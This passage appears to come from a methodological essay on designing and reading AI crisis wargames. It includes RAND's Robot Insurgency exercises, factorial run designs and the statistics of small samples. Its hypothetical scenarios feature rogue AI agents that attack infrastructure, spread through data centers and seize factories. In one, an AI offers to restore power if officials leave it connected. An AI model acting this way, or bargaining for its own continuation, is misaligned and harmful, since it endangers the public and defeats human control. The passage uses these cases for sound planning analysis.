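This dispute matters less if experts can agree on reliable probabilities for AI. So far they have not, although some of their apparent disagreement comes from forecasting different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, discuss a large expert survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. They also cite a 2026 update from members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. They report that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. An AI could automate AI research long before it outperformed people at every task, so dates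 near 2030 for the first and 2047 for the second could both be roughly right.

Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, who work in the same organizations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. One reason is that they disagree about how AI progress works. Some expect AI systems that automate AI research to compress years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps inside a laboratory where outsiders cannot see it. Others expect steady improvement with plenty of warning. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or new ideas to hold progress back for a decade or more. If the first group is right, officials might have only days to respond to a rogue AI far more capable than the one they prepared for.

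AGI has not arrived and no forecast of it has been resolved, so nobody can choose between forecasters by checking who has been right before. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Decision makers' values also differ. For example, a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may weigh security against innovation differently.

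All three parts of the definition of deep uncertainty therefore apply. The forecasts also support part of the decision analysts' case, because they show that experts will give numbers for even the most speculative events. But there is no good reason to rely on one expert's numbers over another's.

This evidence is indirect, though. Officials cannot learn from a date for AGI whether a rogue AI or China launched a particular attack, and investigators might answer that question within days. Some parts of a crisis, such as how long a hospital's generators can run, are not deeply uncertain. Analysts can use ordinary probabilities for those parts and keep the plausible set for the rest.

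### Deep-uncertainty methods in AI policy

Several recent works apply ideas from this field to AI policy. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that regulators face deep uncertainty, so they should be able to act early, adjust their rules as conditions change, and set risk thresholds that suit complex systems. An older article, *AI under great uncertainty*, also recommends adaptive policies and open deliberation about values. Sarma and colleagues want planners to stop debating the date of AGI and prepare for a range of futures, with explicit triggers for reconsidering their plans. Their proposed triggers include AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

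Mengesha applies robust decision making to the safety policies of AI companies. He proposes a public registry built around a library of crisis scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans that state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act under the conditions they had set.

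An independent panel with rotating membership would choose the scenarios, so it would in effect choose the plausible set for the whole industry. A company could file an excellent plan for every scenario in the library and still have no plan for the crisis that occurs. Mengesha proposes updating the library after drills and real incidents, which would help with later crises but not the first.

He argues for the registry without having run policies through many futures. The LessWrong proposal recommends doing this for AI governance, with a model that generates tens of thousands of scenarios, but its author had not seen anyone do it. *Artificial intelligence for wargaming and modeling* (Davis and Bracken, 2025) discusses how AI could help wargame players, and the simulated actors in models, understand an adversary who is acting on mistaken beliefs. That could add futures that like-minded players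 would overlook.

### Shared blind spots and vivid catastrophes

Girven, who works on RAND's Day After AGI exercises, writes that the exercises can help governments and other organizations "stress-test assumptions, identify blind spots". A game can do this when one player knows something the others have missed. It cannot reveal what everyone in the room has missed, and more runs with similar people may not help much. Suppose each group has a 30 percent chance of noticing some important condition. If the groups are independent, the chance that at least one of ten notices it is about 97 percent (1 − 0.7^10). If all ten groups come from professions that never encounter the condition, the chance could be close to zero.

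This is a concern for AI crisis games. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), another report in the RAND series, describes ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts taking part. These are sensible people to invite, but they may have read the same reports and worked for the same institutions. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. The same reasoning applies to the funders of games, since a funder worried about one kind of disaster is likely to commission scenarios about it.

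Computers do not remove the problem, because a program that combines listed conditions leaves out whatever the people who listed them left out, although RAND hopes that methods for deep uncertainty can serve as a "prosthesis for the imagination". *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* warns that if several think tanks adapt the same basic model, they may all fail at the same time, whereas they would have made different mistakes on their own. Its author thinks the benefits outweigh this risk. Language models could also share blind spots, which Sarma and colleagues watched for when they had models from three companies draft most of their report.

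The opposite mistake is to include a catastrophe only because somebody can imagine it vividly. Suppose a player suggests that the rogue AI has hidden a program that will destroy any network officials isolate. In that future, hardening might be worth 0, confrontation 5 and cooperation 80. Hardening's maximum regret then rises from 20 to 80, and cooperation has the lowest, at 70. Because this comparison leaves out probabilities, the far-fetched future has as much influence as a likely one, and the choice changes even if the chance of such a program is one in a million. If officials instead maximized expected value and considered the original three futures equally likely, they would choose cooperation only if the new future's probability were more than 1/13, or about 8 percent.

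Detail can make such a story more convincing when it should make it less so. A chain of five events, each with a 50 percent chance of following from the one before, has about a 3 percent chance of happening in full. In the early 1980s, psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion was only one of many possible causes of a break. Game designers write detailed stories for a living, so they and their players may be especially prone to this error.

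Excluding every unlikely catastrophe would also be a mistake. Sarma and colleagues note that governments plan for a war over Taiwan even if they think it improbable, and they warn against planning only for comfortable futures. Someone also needs to argue for including less dramatic dangers, such as the psychological harm Mengesha mentions, which builds up slowly among vulnerable people who use AI for long periods and would make a dull exercise. For a contested future like the hidden program, analysts can report the choice with and without it, along with the 8 percent threshold, so that people who don't find it credible can see that hardening is still the better choice for them.

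## Designing a game that stress-tests a strategy

A game can train its players well and still be useless for testing a strategy. In *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, Murphy (2017) divides wargames into those that train people, educate them, generate hypotheses or test hypotheses, and argues that each purpose constrains the design differently. He argues that games can test hypotheses, contrary to common belief, though he does not expect a single game to settle a question.

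RAND researchers tried to turn the political-military game into a research tool at the end of the Cold War. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, needed a system for recording the play and a design that let them change a key variable and run the game again. Political-military games usually lack both. A test of robustness needs them, and it must also put the strategy into futures where it could fail.

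### Naming the decision and the claim

In the 1990s, the US Army planned its future forces using large experiments that combined field exercises, simulators with human operators, and computer simulations. In *Improving the Analytic Contribution of Advanced Warfighting Experiments*, Lucas, Bankes and Vye (1998) proposed a "credible uses" method for getting more analysis out of these experiments. It requires an explicit link between each experiment and the decision it is meant to support. To choose the experiments, they combined exploratory modeling with the statistical theory of experimental design.

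The same method suits an AI crisis game. Suppose the US government is deciding whether to adopt a standing plan for responding to cyberattacks by AI agents of unknown origin. The game would test the claim that officials who follow the plan will keep hospitals supplied with power and avoid blaming the wrong attacker, whatever the facts of the attack turn out to be. It is worth running as a test only if some result could affect whether the government adopts the plan.

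The claim being tested also determines how many runs the designers need. As with a computer model, one convincing failure refutes the claim that the plan always works, but no practical number of successes can prove it. To show that the plan is better than an alternative, designers need to test both, which doubles the number of runs.

Designers also have to define failure before anyone plays. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) describe 24 games they ran for the Center for Strategic and International Studies about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. They judged every run by whether Taiwan would remain autonomous. The scale went from Chinese victory through three kinds of stalemate to Chinese defeat, based on factors such as how many ports and airfields the invaders held. American losses did not affect the score, so the United States could lose two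 aircraft carriers in a run that still counted as a success.

In the invented example, the plan fails if hospital generators run out of fuel before the power returns, or if the government publicly names the wrong attacker.

### Writing the strategy down before play

The plan itself has four instructions:

- order the shutdown of all infected networks at once;
- name no attacker until investigators have finished their work;
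- ask China to shut down its own infected networks;
- make no deal with the AI.

Without a written plan, each group would bring its own strategy, and analysts could mistake a difference between groups for an effect of the scenario. Cancian and colleagues warn of this with two runs whose scenarios differed only in how competent Taiwan's ground forces were. One group of players fired its missiles as quickly as possible and the other saved them. An analyst comparing the runs might conclude that the quality of Taiwan's army affects how fast missiles run out, when the players had made different choices.

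But ordering the players to follow the plan would hide whether officials are likely to stick to it. A compromise is to present the plan as standing government policy and let the players depart from it if they say when and why. The organizers can then record two results for each run, whether the group followed the plan and whether it avoided failure.

Suppose a group accuses Russia on the second day, and Russia turns out to be innocent. This run is evidence that officials might abandon the plan under pressure, but not that the plan would have failed if they had followed it. Analysts might then make the plan easier to follow, for instance by giving the president something to say in public while the investigation continues.

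### Choosing conditions that could break it

Each instruction depends on something that could go wrong. The shutdown might fail. The attacker might be a rogue AI or a state that controls the AI agents, and officials waiting for investigators to find out which could come under pressure to guess. China might refuse to help. The AI might stay silent, or it might contact officials and offer to restore the power if they leave it connected. These four conditions have two possible values each, which gives 16 (2^4) futures.

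Cancian and colleagues looked for variables that were both uncertain and likely to have a large effect on the outcome. They found some of these only during play. After several runs, they saw that much depended on whether an American cruise missile, the JASSM, could hit moving ships. Published sources were unclear about this, so the researchers made it a variable. They eventually had 25 variables. Even with only two values each, these would produce 2^25 scenarios, or about 33.5 million.

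The researchers also tried to overturn their main result, which was that a Chinese invasion would probably fail as long as Taiwan fought back and American forces joined the war. China did better in the runs with pessimistic assumptions, but it never clearly won. The researchers therefore worked out what a Chinese victory would require and built a scenario around it, called Ragnarok. In Ragnarok, Japan stayed neutral and did not let the United States fight from its bases there, American bombers could not operate effectively, and China won. The researchers do not present this as a likely future, but it shows that officials' confidence in the main result should depend heavily on the alliance with Japan.

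The conditions also have to be consistent with each other. If China were behind the cyberattack, "China cooperates" would mean that the attacker was pretending to help, which is a different problem from a neutral China that helps. The example therefore assumes that another state was responsible. This keeps the conditions separate but leaves out the future that mattered most in the earlier strategy table, so the designers would have to report that future as untested or add runs for it.

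### Eight runs out of sixteen

With 12 players and two hours per run, playing all 16 futures once would take 384 player-hours. Playing a balanced half would take 8 runs and 192 player-hours. To choose that half, the designers can count how many of four values (rogue AI, shutdown fails, China refuses, AI silent) each future contains and keep those with an even count.

| Run | Attacker | Shutdown | China | AI |
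|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State | Works | Cooperates | Communicates |
| 2 | State | Works | Refuses | Silent |
| 3 | State | Fails | Cooperates | Silent |
| 4 | State | Fails | Refuses | Communicates |
| 5 | Rogue AI | Works | Cooperates | Silent |
| 6 | Rogue AI | Works | Refuses | Communicates |
| 7 | Rogue AI | Fails | Cooperates | Communicates |
| 8 | Rogue AI | Fails | Refuses | Silent |

Each value appears in four runs, every combination of two values in two runs, and every combination of three in one. For example, if the plan always fails when the shutdown fails and China refuses, it will fail in runs 4 and 8. If a failure requires one exact combination of all four values, there is only an even chance that the half includes that combination.

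Halving the runs makes some effects impossible to tell apart, a problem statisticians call confounding. Two conditions interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In this half, the interaction between any two conditions can't be separated from the interaction between the remaining two.

Suppose the groups name the wrong attacker only in runs 2, 3, 6 and 7. One explanation is that players take messages as a sign of a human government and silence as a sign of a machine. They would then misidentify a state whose AI stays silent (runs 2 and 3) and a rogue AI that communicates (runs 6 and 7). But these are also the only runs with mixed news, in which the shutdown works but China refuses, or the shutdown fails but China cooperates. Perhaps mixed news makes officials nervous, so they name a culprit too early.

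A ninth run could help show whether players blame a rogue AI because they misread its silence or because mixed news makes them nervous. In this run, a state attacks, the shutdown works, China cooperates and the AI stays silent. Players who misread silence would still blame a rogue AI, but there would be no mixed news to make them nervous. The designers could choose this run after seeing the first eight.

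With human players, a pattern can also appear by luck. Suppose none of the conditions matters, and four of the eight groups fail for unrelated reasons. There are 70 ways to pick four runs out of eight, and in 8 of them the failures are exactly the four runs that share one value of a condition, such as those in which China refuses. The chance of a perfect match by luck is therefore about 11 percent.

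In all of Cancian and colleagues' pessimistic runs, the JASSM could not hit ships at sea, and most of these runs added at least three more assumptions that favored China. This unbalanced design was a sensible way to test whether their main result would hold under very unfavorable conditions, but it is poorly suited to measuring the effect of each assumption. They say that they do not claim to have identified causes.

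### One opening and different hidden truths

All eight groups should start with the same scenario, in which an attack of unknown origin has cut the power to several hospitals. The experts' briefing should also be identical, with the same facts and the same gaps. Groups should learn the truth about the four conditions only in the second turn. If the first briefing hinted at a rogue AI in some runs, groups might make different first decisions, and the designers could not tell whether a later failure came from the decision or from the conditions in that run.

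Because all eight groups start with the same opening, analysts can also use the first turn to see how much groups differ when they face the same situation. The designers should assign groups to futures at random. The facilitator should not learn which future a group will face until the first turn is over, because a facilitator who knows could inadvertently reveal it.

Designers can save resources by having 12 players make the first decision together, then splitting them into two groups of six that face different futures. Both groups start from the same decision, but they also share the discussion that led to it, so analysts cannot count them as two independent runs.

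A simple two-move game can reach many players. The Hoover Institution's *International Crisis Stability War Game* records a series on nuclear crises, held from 2017 to 2020 with 580 players in 115 teams. The designers varied the cyber weaknesses in the systems that control nuclear weapons to see whether this affected the stability of the crisis. Each team had three to five members and made two separate moves, with no opposing team and no adjudication. This format lets researchers compare teams' choices, but testing whether a choice works requires someone to decide what it leads to.

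### Stating the adjudication rules

Cancian and colleagues based most of their rules on past battles and data about weapons. For example, when China fires a salvo of 25 supersonic missiles at a group of ships, an umpire rolls a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 6, no missile gets through, and on a 20 the whole group is lost. A critic who thinks this is too generous to the defenders can propose a different table of outcomes. The researchers suspected that their figure for missile defense was optimistic, so they tried a less favorable one in some runs.

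Rules also have to stay the same for runs to be comparable. CSIS says it used one set of rules throughout, but admits to slight changes in response to players' expertise. For example, several players with experience in the Pacific pointed out that the US Navy always keeps submarines in the Philippine Sea, so the researchers added them to the game. Such corrections may make the model more accurate, but they also make earlier runs slightly less comparable with later ones.

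In the AI example, suppose the designers write these rules for hospitals, whose generators last until day 7:

- if the shutdown works, power returns 3 days after officials order it;
- if it fails but China cooperates, power returns after 6 days;
- if it fails and China refuses, power returns after 9 days.

Officials can give the order on day 1 at the earliest. Power then returns on day 4, 7 or 10, so the plan fails in runs 4 and 8 whatever the players do. The designers can work this out on paper before inviting anyone. Filling 24 seats to confirm it would be a waste, and presenting it as a finding of the game would be worse. As Cancian and colleagues put it, analysts must not confuse the insights of a wargame with those of the modeling behind it.

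The better response is to revise the plan before play. If the government also delivers enough fuel to keep the generators running until day 10, every future can be survived, but the deadline for ordering the shutdown varies. It is day 7 if the shutdown works, day 4 if it fails and China cooperates, and day 1 if it fails and China refuses. Officials make their first decision without knowing which deadline applies. The result now depends on how long a group of worried people will wait before disconnecting the country's networks, which the rules do not determine.

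In the example, the designers also set China's answer as a condition. CSIS did the same with Japan, deciding before each run whether and when it would enter the war instead of having experts debate the question during play or rolling a die. Setting the answer lets designers test a strategy against both possibilities. The runs then provide no evidence about which answer is more likely, even if the players found China's refusal entirely believable.

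### Recording reasons

The plan might fail because it is flawed, because the players misunderstood a rule, or because they did not believe the scenario and stopped trying. The final score is the same in all three cases, so analysts need a record of what the players were thinking.

A game's result can be misleading on its own. In one CSIS run, the Chinese player tried to defend China's coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the invasion fleet in the first turn. Cancian and colleagues write that they would have reached a highly erroneous conclusion if this had been their only game. They could recognize the run as an outlier because they knew what the player had tried to do and because other strategies turned out much better for China.

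In the AI example, each player could privately write down four things before the group starts talking: what to do first, who probably launched the attack, how confident the player is, and what evidence would change the player's mind. Eight runs would produce 96 separate answers to the same opening. These answers are better evidence of what individuals think than the eight group decisions are, because a forceful chair can sway the whole group. They are weaker evidence of what a group will do, because officials in a crisis talk to one another.

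After the second turn, the players could answer the same questions again and mark any point where they departed from the plan. These notes might help distinguish between the two explanations of the wrong accusations. If players in runs 2 and 3 wrote that no government would attack without making demands, they misread the silence. But people are not always aware of their reasons and may make them sound neater afterward, so answers written before the outcome is known are more reliable.

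### Reporting failures and untested futures

A published account of the game should list every run, with its conditions, whether the group followed the plan, and how the run ended. It should also list the futures nobody played, which in the example are the other eight combinations, the attack by China, and anything else the designers considered and left out.

Even routine bookkeeping is easy to get wrong. Cancian and colleagues give the number of pessimistic runs as 19 in one place and 18 in another, and they count 13 stalemates among them but list only 12. Their main result does not depend on these numbers, but a reader cannot use them to calculate how often a particular assumption led to a stalemate. A table with one row for each run would have prevented the problem.

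Failures deserve more space than successes because officials can act on them. For each failure, the account should give the conditions, the decision that led to it, and the game's rule that turned the decision into a failure. A reader who rejects the rule can then discount that failure and keep the others.

### What a few runs can show

Suppose the revised plan survives all eight runs. If it really fails in a share *p* of such games, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

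*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs with no failures | Highest compatible failure rate | Player-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 96 |
| 8 | 31% | 192 |
| 16 | 17% | 384 |
| 59 | 5% | 1,416 |

A plan that survives four runs could still fail in more than half of all such games, and one that survives eight could still fail in almost a third. If the plan fails in one of the eight runs, its failure rate could, by the same standard, be as high as 47 percent.

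When the eight runs use eight different futures, the 31 percent applies to the average failure rate across those futures. The plan could fail half the time in one of them, and a single run of that future would have an even chance of missing the problem. The formula also requires the runs to be independent. If early players tell later ones who launched the attack, eight runs may provide little more evidence than one.

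These rates describe games with these rules and similar players, not the probability that the plan will fail in a real crisis. The designers chose the eight futures to put pressure on the plan, regardless of how likely each one was. The players also know that no patients will die, and the rule that power returns in nine days may be wrong. In a later CSIS project on nuclear escalation over Taiwan (reproduced in The Republic of Agora, 2024), three games ended in a nuclear holocaust. Officials should take this as a warning that such a war could escalate that far and study how it happened, but they can't calculate the risk of nuclear war from the share of games that ended this way.

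Comparing two conditions takes more runs than looking for a failure. Suppose groups fail 20 percent of the time when the AI is silent and 60 percent of the time when it communicates. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the designers would need more than 20 runs in each condition. If the failure rate with communication were 40 percent, they would need about 80 in each.

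### Getting hundreds of runs

SIGNAL, an experimental wargame from Sandia National Laboratories and the University of California, Berkeley, was an attempt to reach such numbers. Three players lead the invented countries of Green, Purple and Orange, and only Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. In each round, the players signal possible actions, trade and negotiate, then carry out some of the actions they signaled. They score points for territory, population and resources, and can win without fighting.

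In *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*, Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020) report 44 plays of a board wargame, held at four events between December 2018 and April 2019, and about 500 of an online version. As in a medical trial, one group of players has a certain weapon available and another plays an otherwise identical game without it. In the board games, early conflict seemed to keep players in conflict later. The researchers took this to suggest that simulated actors in models of such conflicts will need a memory that reaches back far enough.

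*Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) describes how the game attracted so many players. Fixed rules limited what players could do, so nobody had to adjudicate. The online version ran in a web browser, and a computer could take over for anyone who dropped out. Even with an audience in the thousands, people often waited several minutes without finding two others to play with, so staff took turns on "play duty" to fill in for the missing players. About a third of the players were unpaid members of the public.

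Most of these online players have never advised a president. Lakkaraju and colleagues reply that they aim to detect whether behavior changes when one condition changes, and that this comparison can be valid within the game even if players would behave differently in real life. This is correct, but a strategist wants to know about the world outside the game. A difference between two sets of online players carries over to officials only if the new weapon would affect officials in roughly the same way, which the researchers regard as a question for further experiments. Language models could play thousands of such games at little cost, but the results would primarily be evidence about how language models play.

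The most useful lesson from SIGNAL for testing an AI crisis plan may be the order in which its team worked. The team first wrote down what it would vary and measure, then built a prototype and tested it as a board game. If the tests went badly, it redesigned the game or narrowed the question before collecting any data. Designers who can run a game only eight times have even more reason to test it first, because a confusing rule that ruins one run loses them an eighth of their evidence.

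### Control and openness

All these demands make a game more rigid, because the players work with someone else's plan under conditions and rules set in advance. Arvid Bell and Alexander Bollfrass object to this kind of control in an article on immersive crisis exercises. They argue that current wargaming works well for military problems with fixed tools and clear boundaries, and that a control cell, the group that adjudicates moves, enforces those boundaries. Real crises are chaotic and develop in several directions at once, so Bell and Bollfrass propose "dynamic, deep, and decentralized" exercises, in which participants drive events through their dealings with one another and no control cell is needed. They held one such exercise, Red Horizon, three times at Harvard with senior civilian and military participants from several countries.

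The Taiwan games show a drawback of controlling which moves players can make. Players often proposed imaginative uses of cyberattacks, special forces and new weapons, but CSIS allowed them only if the country had already demonstrated the capability or had concrete plans to field it. This is a reasonable way to keep out wishful thinking in a game about a 2026 war between armed forces that analysts know well. In a game about a rogue AI, a similar rule could exclude both the AI's most dangerous moves and the officials' best responses, since nobody has managed such a crisis before.

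Openness also makes it hard to explain why outcomes differ. If one group in Red Horizon avoids a war and another does not, the two exercises may have differed in many ways, and nobody can tell which difference mattered. That may be acceptable for Bell and Bollfrass, who mainly want to prepare people for real decisions, but not for testing a written plan, because officials need to know which conditions make the plan fail.

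Designers can begin with open games, in which players are free to invent moves and raise conditions that nobody had thought of, and then fix the conditions and rules for the eight test runs. Cancian and colleagues found a similar division useful among players. Their core group knew the game well and avoided blunders, but tended to settle into familiar strategies. Outsiders brought new ideas, and though most were bad, a few were better than anything the core group had tried.

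Someone will still invent a move during the test. Suppose that in run 3 a player proposes flying patients to hospitals in other states, which the rules do not cover. The adjudicator must rule on the spot, for instance that half the patients can leave within four days. The designers should write the ruling down, apply it if another group has the same idea, and report that runs 1 and 2 took place without it. They should not suggest the move to later groups, because that would change the test halfway through. If evacuation looks promising, they should add it to a revised plan and test that plan in a new set of runs.

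## What published AI crisis games support

RAND's analysts held the Robot Insurgency exercise in spring 2025 to find out what a written plan would have to cover, since they had none to test. Smith and colleagues looked for the issues that players tried to make sense of, the capabilities they wished they had, and the playbooks they thought somebody should write in advance. The exercise would fail as a test of a strategy, but many of its findings don't depend on such a test.

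### Four groups and one future

Four groups played over two months. In the first turn, each group faced the unattributed cyberattack. In the second, set a week later, they learned that rogue AI agents had launched it. By then the agents were taking over factories for unknown reasons.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior government leaders | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
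| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Of the 50 players, 17 worked or had worked in government, and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organizations. The mix varied widely between runs. Everyone in run 4 came from government, while run 3 had one government staff member and nine junior analysts. The attacker was a rogue AI in every run, so the runs are close to replicates, but RAND made small changes to the scenario and to the courses of action it offered the players to sharpen the discussion. Smith and colleagues do not list these changes, so a reader can't tell whether a difference between two runs came from the changes or from the players.

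Analysts who had watched the exercises produced the results by going through notes afterward and picking out the judgments on which each discussion seemed to depend. Notetakers also recorded needs that players only implied, so "participants wanted" sometimes means that an analyst inferred it. Because everyone was listening for open questions and missing tools, the notes are a better record of gaps than of what would have worked.

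The analysts identified seven issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks. Some items came up in every run. For example, players wanted to shut down infected machines selectively but doubted whether the government could do so. All four groups also wanted to attack the rogue AI but did not know how, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data center to electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed the public's reaction. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed, and neither group settled the matter.

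The number of groups that raised a point is a poor guide to its importance. Only one of the four groups pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials could not trust the channels they needed for everything else. Engineers can check this without knowing anything about the game. When a game is meant to find problems, the chance that most groups will miss an important one is a good reason to repeat it, even under identical conditions.

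### Whom to blame, and how to treat China

Every group discussed who had launched the attack, and their preferred responses depended heavily on the answer. If China had done it, players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. Players in all four runs therefore recommended investing in the ability to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly.

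The question of attribution arose in all four groups, but by the formula for small samples, this is compatible with a rate as low as 47 percent among comparable groups. The count is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the decisions RAND set for the first turn included how to respond when it is unclear whom to blame.

The players' reason for caring about attribution is more informative than the fact that they discussed it. They thought a response suited to one attacker could be badly wrong for another, and an outsider can assess that reasoning without trusting the game. In the invented strategy table, for instance, confronting China was the best choice if China was responsible and the worst if anyone else was. One run is enough to raise such a concern, so the exercise supports the claim that attribution matters to players like these and belongs in the analysis.

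The four runs provide no evidence on whether better attribution would lead to better decisions, because every group had the same poor information. Smith and colleagues suggest that players in future runs might be able to analyze and attribute the attack rapidly. If RAND gave this ability to some groups and not others, analysts could see whether it changed what players recommended. They would need many more than four runs to detect anything less than a very large effect, and someone would still have to judge whether the new recommendations were better.

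The players also saw some of the responses as mutually exclusive. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilize rapidly against China around Taiwan while seeking China's close cooperation against a rogue AI. This reasoning, too, is easy to follow and does not depend on how the game ended. The runs support the claim that pursuing one of these responses makes the other harder.

They do not show that the two can never go together, since a single workable combination would refute that claim. Players wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis, and all four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI. Both might help make such a combination possible. Perhaps the United States could strengthen its defenses near Taiwan and use the back channel to explain why. Whether Beijing would believe the explanation depends on how people react to one another. Games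 are most useful for exploring such reactions, but Robot Insurgency had no team playing China.

### Are the no-regret actions really no-regret?

Since the players could not be sure who was responsible, they looked for actions that would make sense regardless. They named three:

- hardening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, including command and communications;
- isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised;
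- making plans to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

Smith and colleagues call these no-regret responses, meaning that officials would take them whatever the origin of the attack. But an action is free of regret only if taking it turns out at least as well as not taking it, whoever the attacker was.

Suppose isolating the data centers does 15 points of harm by interrupting services. It prevents 40 points of damage if a rogue AI is copying itself through them, but only 5 points if Chinese hackers are attacking power stations directly with stolen passwords. Isolation has a net benefit of 25 points in the first case and a net loss of 10 in the second, so it is not a no-regret action. It may still be the right choice. If those are the only two possibilities, isolating has a higher expected value than not isolating when the probability of a rogue AI is above 2/7, or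 about 29 percent.

No run of Robot Insurgency could have supplied such numbers. RAND never tried the actions against another attacker, and it did not really test them against the rogue AI either, because no one adjudicated what the first-turn recommendations had achieved. The players' agreement shows only that these actions seemed sensible to people who did not yet know who had attacked them, and agreement from another forty groups would not be evidence that the actions work.

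Some of the players' other remarks are reasons for doubt. By the second turn, all four groups believed that critical infrastructure was probably heavily compromised, perhaps too badly to recover easily. New defenses do little good around a system that the attacker already controls. In every run, at least some players also wanted to develop AI quickly for cyberdefense, but isolating data centers could remove the computing power they would need. The players also admitted that they did not know what side effects their emergency measures would have on society, so they could not rule out regretting them.

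Making plans to neutralize dangerous machines is the best candidate of the three, because a plan requires few resources and nobody has to carry it out. Carrying it out might stop vehicles delivering food or fuel. Hardening is also much more reliable as a long-term investment than as an improvised measure during an attack.

RAND could test the three actions without many more games. With four possible attackers (China, terrorists, a rogue AI and some other state), there are 12 cases in which to compare taking an action with not taking it. Engineers and economists could probably judge most of these without a game. Games would be worth running for the few that depend on another government's reaction. For example, if the United States began securing its military command systems after a terrorist attack, Beijing might see this as preparation for war and refuse to join the coalition.

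### RAND's other exercises

In a footnote, Smith and colleagues say they will look for trends across enough runs of one scenario to judge which policies are best for the US government and others. They do not say how many runs that would take. If every run has the same hidden facts and no adjudication, no number is enough, because even a thousand runs would show very accurately what groups of this kind recommend but not whether the recommendations work.

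The program has the capacity for a more varied design. According to Girven, it had held 52 runs across nine scenarios by October 2025, using more than 1,400 player-hours. At two hours a run, that is about 700 seats, or 13 to 14 players per run. With 52 runs, RAND could have played all 16 futures of the invented AI crisis plan three times. Instead, it averaged fewer than six runs per scenario. RAND now reports hundreds of simulations.

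RAND has since published further results, but the summaries of its reports on three other sets of exercises contain no policy rankings and no mention of a condition that the designers varied between groups. Girven also listed a report on another scenario, Cyber Surprise, as forthcoming. The summaries' contents are worth judging case by case.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how six groups played a scenario about a race with China. In the scenario, US intelligence first reports that China will spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have already built it and asks for the government's support. Players who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage favored a more aggressive response. Those more concerned about safety were willing to give up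 some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

This is useful because it identifies the beliefs the choice depends on, much as Robalino and Lempert's chart did for climate policy. Officials could argue about whether such an advantage would last, which is a narrower question than what to do about China. But the players brought these beliefs to the game. Someone who already distrusted China might expect the advantage to last and favor an aggressive response, without the first opinion causing the second. Designers could test whether the belief affects the choice by telling half the groups that intelligence analysts expect the advantage to be permanent and the other half that analysts expect it to disappear within months.

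In the Viral Uplift scenario, which was run ten times, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues report that the players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. That may well be a good investment, but the ranking reflects the scenario as much as the players' judgment, because people who have just spent two hours on a simulated pandemic are poorly placed to compare surveillance with, say, backup communications for a cyberattack.

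The European exercises come closest to varying a condition, though they do it within each run. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model funded by the government, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, officials can put pressure on FlowGPT's developer. In the second, a competitor releases the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards. Anyone can download and run this model, so the government loses the leverage it had.

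A strategy of controlling the attacks through FlowGPT's developer fails in the second turn. This one case refutes the claim that such a strategy always works, but the designers wrote the failure into the scenario, so they could have shown this without running the game. They could not simply write in the officials' reactions. The officials found it politically painful to act against a company their own government had backed, because it meant admitting a mistake. They also spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis at all, since nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. Three sessions are enough reason for a ministry to check whether it has such a threshold.

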